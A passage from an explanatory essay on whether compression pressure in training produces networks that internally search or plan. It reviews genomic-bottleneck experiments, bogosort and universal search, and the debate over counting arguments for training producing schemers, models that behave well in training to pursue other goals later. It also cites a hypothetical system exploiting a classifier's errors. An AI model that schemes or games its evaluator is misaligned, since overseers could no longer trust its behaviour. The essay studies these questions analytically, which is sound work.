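| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small color photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| The video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | nearly the trained level | – |

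Random weights give 10 percent accuracy on the digits and photographs. Shuffling the generated weights for the digits reduced accuracy to that level, so the genomic network had captured which connections should be strong, not just the overall spread of strengths.

The uncompressed digit network's features seemed to be tuned to individual digits, while the compressed network's features resembled Gabor filters, striped patterns that detect edges and are useful for many kinds of image. But learning on pictures of clothing was somewhat slower when it started from a genomic network trained on digits than when it started from random weights.

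The genome trained on color photographs worked better on a new task. A network that started from its weights learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that started from the full trained weights, although the genome had 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network with compressed weights reached 50 percent accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the one with uncompressed weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. On their original task, the compressed networks started ahead but did not learn any faster.

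The researchers also trained a simulated cheetah to run. Ordinary training often produced odd gaits, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. Networks generated by a genome 4.9 times smaller ran conventionally from the start. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both kinds of network did poorly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster because they had no odd gait to unlearn. Pressure toward a short description produced a policy that adapted better, with no sign of planning.

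In the most extreme case, BeamRider, a genome with roughly 900 numbers produced a network that chose among nine actions from the pixels on the screen and played almost as well as the trained network. Shuvaev and colleagues didn't test whether their networks compare the outcomes of different plans. The method is also a weak test of whether compression creates planners, because the genomic network only approximates weights that ordinary training has found. If ordinary training doesn't come close to a planner, the method has little chance of finding one.

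The compression figure of 3,500 is less than a hundredth of the biological figure of 600,000. What the larger network learns also feeds back into its genome, whereas animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this difference but expect the overall effect to resemble Darwinian evolution.

### Compressing the learning rules

A genome could specify how connections change with experience instead of the strength of each connection. A Hebbian rule, for example, adjusts a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020) describes agents that start with random connections and use Hebbian rules, chosen by an evolutionary algorithm, to develop useful connections during their lifetime. The agents learned to drive a simulated racing car and control a four-legged robot.

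This method does not compress anything. Each connection has its own rule with up to five adjustable numbers, so the "genome" is larger than a plain list of connection strengths. Testing the bottleneck requires the connections to share a small number of rules.

*Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020) tried to learn a few shared rules directly and found it hard. Training has to work out both the rules and which connections use each one, and each is hard to work out without the other. In 2021, Joachim Pedersen and Sebastian Risi avoided this problem by starting with one rule per connection, then repeatedly merging similar rules and retraining the network. According to *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis*, this greatly reduced the number of rules and improved performance in environments the agents had not met before.

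This is direct but limited evidence that compression can favor learning rules that generalize. A Hebbian rule is not a search in the narrow sense, because it adjusts connections without comparing candidates. But an animal that tries several ways of opening a nut and keeps the one that works is searching among behaviors, even if it never imagines an outcome before acting. A bottleneck that favored this kind of learning would support Hubinger's idea that a compact program learns as it runs, but it would not show that the program plans.

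### Modules that repeat

The clearest result concerns repeated structure. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network from copies of one module with 20 to 80 neurons. In one task, the network received a stream of binary digits and had to report whether the number of 1s among the last *n* digits was odd, for every *n* from 1 to a limit *N*. In a second task, it had to compare the latest digit with earlier ones. Whenever the network was more than 98 percent accurate, the researchers raised *N* by one and added another module.

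The modules share their internal connections, but each also needs connections from the module before it. The researchers trained these connections between modules in two ways. In one version, gradient descent adjusted each connection directly. In the other, training adjusted only a small network that generated each connection from the positions of its two neurons and the module's number.

With direct training, the number of weights grows in proportion to *N* and to the square of the module size. Linking the 39 modules needed for *N* = 40 takes 243,200 weights if each module has 80 neurons. The small network needs orders of magnitude fewer, and the number hardly changes as *N* grows. It can stay so small because the links it generates are similar from one module to the next, with an average correlation of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained links. Two to six basic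 patterns were enough to reconstruct 90 percent of the generated links, while the directly trained ones needed more than 20.

The generated links also tolerated random disturbances better, at least in modules with fewer than 60 neurons. But some generating networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting weights. The researchers trained both versions with gradient descent and left evolutionary training and a detailed study of what the networks compute to future work.

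These tasks don't require search. A network can find the parity of the last *n* digits by taking the parity of the *n* − 1 digits before the latest one and flipping it if the latest digit is 1. The same step works at every length, so the shortest solution repeats it in every module. The bottleneck favored this kind of fixed, looping procedure.

The wiring of real brains is also repetitive. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a few patterns of connection between cell types describe much of the wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that these patterns recur across cortical areas and mammal species. If there were 20 types, a table of how strongly each type connects to every type, including itself, would have 400 entries, or 3,200 bits at eight bits per entry, however many neurons the cortex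 contained. The table saves space partly by leaving out which individual neurons connect.

### Reflexes, learning and planning

The bottleneck may favor several things, with much stronger evidence for some than for others. The evidence for repeated wiring is strong in both brains and artificial networks. Innate reflexes also compress well, because a rule such as "flee from a shape that looms overhead" applies to many situations. Mice respond defensively to looming shapes, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* cites newly hatched turtles heading for the sea as a similar case. The compressed BeamRider network suggests that a tiny genome can encode this kind of policy and have it work immediately.

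The evidence on learning is mixed. Merging Hebbian rules helped agents in new environments, and the compressed cheetah adapted faster to stronger gravity. But the compressed image networks learned their original task no faster than networks that started from random weights. Animals clearly inherit the ability to learn, but Zador attributes this to changing environments, an explanation that doesn't depend on the size of the genome.

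None of the experiments tested for planning. A test would need a task in which looking ahead beats any rule of the same length, such as finding a way through a new maze on every trial, and a network with enough running time to look ahead. Researchers could then shrink the genome in steps and check whether the networks switch from following rules to comparing routes. If planners appeared only under tight compression, that would support the funnel claim. If they appeared at every genome size, that would suggest the task caused the planning, and if the networks kept using rules, that would be evidence against the claim.

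### Culture or individual search

Some readers of Vendrov's post thought human success already answers the question. One commented that Vendrov overestimated the bottleneck and that humans would hardly have done so well without search, and asked what an algorithm as capable as a person but without search would look like.

Vendrov replied that search is not what sets humans apart from other species. He found the "cultural intelligence hypothesis" much more plausible. It holds that language and imitation let people accumulate knowledge and cooperate on a huge scale, without individuals needing to be especially good at thinking or searching. He gave the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which he thought was superhuman but very probably did not evaluate many possibilities before acting.

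The commenter did not see culture as a rival explanation, because search could be useful to every species and culture could still matter. People built printing presses and steam engines without a long process of evolutionary trial and error, which the commenter thought a bundle of heuristics would have needed.

The steam engine is a good argument against the idea that people run only on inherited heuristics, but a weaker one against learned heuristics, because learning within a lifetime is much faster than evolution. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, conservatively assumes that a brain updates itself twice per second, which comes to about 1.6 billion updates in 25 years, roughly one human generation. Pope adds that culture passes some of what each generation learns to the next, which works like giving a network better training data. An engineer could therefore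 start from a large stock of learned methods that no genome contains. Still, somebody had to find each method first, and cultural transmission alone doesn't show whether they found it by planning, tinkering or luck.

Vendrov and the commenter eventually suspected that they meant different things by "search". The commenter thought AlphaZero's move-choosing network was searching even in a single pass, and that a narrower sense excluding this was not very interesting for alignment. Vendrov said he meant both programs that literally go through solutions one by one and programs that behave as if they did, especially in situations unlike those in training. He doubted that people solve problems by comparing many candidates, and the steam engine example doesn't show that they do. It does show that people are general problem solvers, which the commenter's argument needed.

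## Whether the argument proves too much

The compression argument predicts that humans plan, but this is weak evidence for it if it also predicts optimizers where there are none. An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would establish something false. One of its premises must then be wrong, but the false result doesn't show which one.

### The shortest sorting program

Vendrov's example was bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is a search in the narrow sense, because it generates arrangements and tests each one against an objective. If only description length mattered, a network trained to sort would learn bogosort. A list of 20 different items has about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements (20!), so at a billion shuffles per second bogosort would take about 77 years on average.

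Levin's universal search extends the method behind his *Kt* measure, trying all programs in phases, to any task whose answers a program can check, such as sorting a list, getting through a maze or solving a Sudoku. It checks each output the programs produce and returns the first one that passes.

If some program of *l* bits finds and checks the right answer in *t* steps, universal search finishes within a small multiple of 2^*l* × *t* steps. Because 2^*l* doesn't grow with the size of the problem, universal search is as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. But for the 4,000-bit program that solved the maze, 2^*l* is about 10^1,204.

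A universal search program needs only a few instructions, an interpreter and a checker. If length alone decided what training finds, networks trained on very different tasks would contain programs that differed only in the checker. No network could run such a program for long enough to get an answer.

The mistake is to count a program's length and ignore its running time. Even adding only one bit for each doubling of running time, as Levin does, corrects most of it. The maze program totaled 4,020 bits on this measure. Universal search would total about 4,020 bits for the time it takes to find that program, plus its own length. It could have the lower total only when the answer is so short that trying every possible answer is quick.

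Bogosort is harder to exclude this way. For 20 items, the shuffling adds about 61 bits, as much as eight characters of code, so a sensible sorting program that is ten characters longer could still have the higher total. A fixed budget of operations is much stricter. The network in Vendrov's example performs 5 billion operations per input. Bogosort would exceed that on a list of 12 items, which takes 479 million shuffles on average, with at least a dozen operations each.

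In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger accepted the strange conclusion for unlimited computation. He wrote that many short but powerful optimizers can use vast amounts of computation, and that the simplest program for a complex enough task is probably one of them. He added in a note that the example doesn't straightforwardly carry over to real machine learning. Bogosort therefore refutes any version of the argument that measures length in ordinary code and ignores running time, but not a version that requires the network to have enough computation to run the search.

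### Ginsberg's question about planners

Ginsberg counted circuits to show that most policies need enormous ones. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so he asked whether the same arithmetic would prove planning impossible. He answered that people intuitively feel they can solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that programs might do the same. He expected such programs to struggle as much as people do with complex and unexpected situations.

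He also admitted how delicate this answer was. He believed that a computer could plan only because he thought a machine could imitate his own methods, and this in turn depended on the world behaving predictably.

Ginsberg's count applies only if the right policy is a typical function, and a policy that a small planner can carry out is not typical. The planner is itself a small circuit, so its policy is one of the rare functions that need few gates. The count therefore gives no reason to think that a set of rules for the same task has to be large. Predictability makes short rules possible as well as short planners, as Chapman's block-stacking program showed. Ginsberg's arithmetic is evidence against using a table for arbitrary situations, but it doesn't settle the choice between rules and search.

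He had other reasons to prefer planning. A chess player might plan to attack the opponent's queen, expect it to move to a certain square, and see a checkmate that follows. If the opponent leaves the queen where it is, the player can assume that capturing it will win. A universal plan has to specify the reply to every possible move, good or bad, in full detail.

A planner can also make better decisions by thinking longer, and Ginsberg suggested this ability as a definition of cognitive behavior. He considered a fixed, approximate policy reasonable for a video game but too inflexible for tasks where extra thought helps. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 rating points from searching, so the benefit can be very large. But a network that chooses its action in a single pass can't think longer, so this advantage doesn't explain why training would put a search inside that pass.

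### Image classifiers and simple animals

Image classification is a useful test of the argument. Photographs vary too much for any network to store a label for every possible one, and training favors simple functions. If these facts alone implied that a trained network is an optimizer, they would also imply that image classifiers search.

A classifier could search by generating possible scenes, working out what each would look like, and returning the label of the scene that best matches the photograph. Suppose a scene has ten features, such as the type of object, its position and the lighting, with ten possible values each. That makes 10^10 scenes, and comparing each with a photograph of 10,000 pixels takes at least 10^14 operations, 20,000 times Vendrov's budget. A cleverer search would try fewer scenes, but its weights would still have to contain a model of how objects look from every side.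 Rules that detect ears and whiskers need much less information in the weights. So the premises that a search has the shorter description and that the network can run it probably both fail, and the full argument doesn't predict that the classifier will search.

The related argument about diverse environments handles this case less well. On that argument, run-time optimization is worthwhile when the number of instances, *N*, is large and each needs its own policy. For photographs, *N* is in the millions if every photograph is an instance, but it may be only a thousand if every kind of object is one. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a note that *N* is "somewhat vague", because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. They suggest holding *N* constant at every level but one and asking how the environment's variety changes at that level.

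That works for comparing ten mazes with a million, but it doesn't give a value of *N* for a single task, so we can't use the formula to predict whether image classification is varied enough to favor search. Anyone who picks the level after examining the network can make the formula fit either result.

The worm *C. elegans* has more than enough room in its genome to list its neural connections, so its genome doesn't need to compress them and the argument doesn't apply to it. Mice are a better test because a mammal's genome is far too small for such a list. But a mouse's innate response to a looming shape needs only a short rule, even if mice plan in other situations. Hubinger and colleagues' contrast between plants and animals with nervous systems is therefore too broad if it implies that all such animals search in the narrow sense. Compression can produce a reflex where a reflex is good enough,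 so the argument for search also requires a task that short rules can't solve.

### Facts that strong pressure should remove

Language models store huge numbers of facts. If pressure toward short descriptions were strong enough to replace heuristics with a search, it might remove these facts too, depending on how much the facts improve the model's predictions.

Suppose training minimizes

bits to describe the data + *s* × bits to describe the model,

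where *s* is the strength of the pressure. The details of one invented person in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments took about 47 bits. If storing them saves 500 bits of prediction error over the whole of training, the model should keep them as long as 47*s* is less than 500, so for any *s* below about 10.6.

Suppose that a search takes 40,000 fewer bits than a set of rules, as in the delivery robot example. If the search predicts just as well, any *s* above zero favors it. The model can still keep its facts, because the search makes only the rules redundant, so the objection fails in this case.

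But if the search predicts slightly worse, the stored facts limit how much worse it can be and still be favored. With *s* at most 10.6, the shorter description makes up for a loss of at most about 425,000 bits, or about 0.00000004 bits per token over ten trillion training tokens. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a model that keeps many rarely used facts can't be under very strong pressure to be short. Such a model would use a search only if it predicted almost exactly as well as the rules, or better.

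Redundant facts would be a more direct test. A network that can derive an answer doesn't need to store it too, so even weak pressure should eventually remove the stored copy. But Basareh's networks used redundancy only after thorough tuning, and a few of Varma's kept a mixture of memorizing and computing. If training leaves redundant answers in place, it may also leave redundant heuristics alongside a search.

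### Counting arguments and overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, made their version of the objection against a different argument, the "counting argument" Carlsmith had discussed. It concerns whether training might produce schemers, models that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The argument is that a wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme, while a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. More of the possible models are schemers, so one should expect training to find one.

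Belrose and Pope built a parallel argument with a false conclusion. In this argument, a network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on that data. More of the possible networks therefore overfit, and we should expect training to find one of them.

They applied this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions. About 10^430,096,561 of them get every training example right. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of those also gets at least half of the remaining sums right, yet networks do learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues also produced networks that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, by rewarding them for poor performance on a separate set of examples.

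Belrose and Pope say the error is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. The post concludes that counting gives some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how systems are actually trained.

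The compression argument gives short policies more weight than long ones, and Hubinger replied along these lines in the comments on Belrose and Pope's post. He agreed that counting functions would predict overfitting but said we should count programs instead. Suppose a program that captures the pattern in the data takes 1,000 bits, while one that memorizes the data takes 2,000, plus *m* more to specify what happens on new inputs. There are 2^*m* ways to fill in those extra bits, but if a program's bits come from coin tosses, each memorizing program has a probability of only 2^−(2,000 + *m*). Together, the memorizing programs have a probability of 2^−2,000, while the program that captures the pattern has a probability of 2^−1,000. So if we count programs, we should expect networks to generalize.

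Belrose objected that this isn't indifference, because it builds in a strong preference for short programs, and saw no reason to expect results about abstract computers to hold for neural networks. Belrose might agree that schemers were likely under Hubinger's assumptions, but took this as a reason to reject those assumptions as a model of deep learning. Hubinger granted that applying such theory to real systems is "quite fraught". Their dispute was about the third premise of the compression argument, that training favors short policies.

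Later measurements support part of Hubinger's reply. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how much of the space of weight settings belongs to networks that behave almost exactly like a given trained one. For a small language model, Pythia 31M, the chance of drawing such a network at random is about one in 10^360,000,000. That number alone is weak evidence about what training will find, because training also selects for low error. The more relevant result is that networks that overfit took up less space than those that generalized, which the researchers interpret to mean that the overfit networks have longer descriptions.

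Pakman and colleagues consider the preference for simple functions more fundamental than volume. Whether a region of weight space generalizes well depends on data outside the training set, so saying that the regions that generalize well are large doesn't explain much.

Belrose and Pope also drew a parallel to arguments from simplicity. By the same reasoning, they argued, an overfitting network should be simpler than one that generalizes, because it could compute something very simple, such as a constant, outside its training examples. Carlsmith replied that switching from one function on the training data to a very different one elsewhere doesn't seem simple. The addition example supports his reply if simplicity is measured by description length. Listing 992 pairs of numbers with their sums takes about 40,000 bits, while a program that adds might take 1,000. The list would be shorter only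 if it had fewer than about 25 examples.

Even so, generalization doesn't show that networks search. Carlsmith imagined someone named Bob in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know Bob's tastes, it is reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food. That he went golfing, although the city has far more movie theaters than golf courses, is little evidence of which restaurant he chose. Similarly, knowing that training favors general solutions over memorized ones doesn't tell us whether it favors a search or a compact set of rules.

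One of Belrose and Pope's criticisms applies directly to the compression argument. Like Carlsmith, they warn that "simple" may just mean "likely", in which case calling a policy simple gives no independent reason to expect it. Otherwise, "simple" has to refer to a preference researchers have found in real networks. Belrose and Pope think such preferences count against scheming, partly because deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. If so, deep networks would also struggle with a search that takes many steps in sequence.

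### How defenders can answer

The 2019 paper claims only that compression favors a shorter policy "all else being equal". This answers the bogosort objection, since a program that never finishes differs from one that does in more than length. But the phrase could also excuse almost any failed prediction, because two real policies always differ in something besides length. It is useful only if researchers say beforehand which differences matter and how large they can be.

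A second answer is that the pull toward search is a matter of degree and grows as tasks become more varied. More variety does remove narrow rules. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the far right, and the agent learned to head right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. But heading for a visible coin can also be a rule, so variety may only replace a narrow rule with a better one. Variety favors search when every short rule fails on some of the new cases.

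Defenders can also point out that the 2019 paper predicted a "heuristic-guided tree search" for games such as chess, not blind enumeration. Such a search could fit a realistic budget, and the model would still store a great deal of knowledge. But the heuristics would then make up most of the program and shape what it does. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The choice depends on which plans the language model suggests as well as on the classifier's objective. If the language model proposes a huge number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect the system to exploit the classifier's mistakes rather than find cunning ways to reduce lawsuits. For instance, it might have staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

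Carlsmith disagreed with their broader view that goals are only a way of describing behavior. He noted that people act on goals they explicitly represent, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. Still, if heuristics propose the candidates that a network searches through, finding that search wouldn't by itself show that the network pursues its objective in every situation.

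### The argument with its conditions

With these answers built in, the argument says that pressure toward short descriptions will tend to produce a policy that searches if four conditions hold:

1. Training presents more distinct situations than the network can store answers for.
2. The search, its objective, its heuristics and the knowledge it needs take up less space in the weights than any search-free policy that performs as well. This includes every repetition of a loop that the network has to store separately.
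3. The network can run the search within its fixed amount of computation, and no better use of that computation exists.
4. Training prefers shorter encodings strongly enough for the difference to matter, and a series of small improvements leads to the search.

Bogosort and universal search fail the third condition, and an image classifier that compares whole scenes probably fails the second and third, so none of them counts against this version of the argument. Overfitting doesn't either, because a list of answers is longer than a general rule except when the training set is very small.

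Other parts of the objection remain. Ginsberg's question shows that a short search is possible only in a world with regularities, but those regularities may also allow short rules, so the second condition must be established separately for each task. The claim that variety favors search lacks an agreed measure of variety for a single task. Stored facts put an upper limit on the pressure in the fourth condition, and Belrose and Pope's complaint about the word "simple" also applies to that condition.
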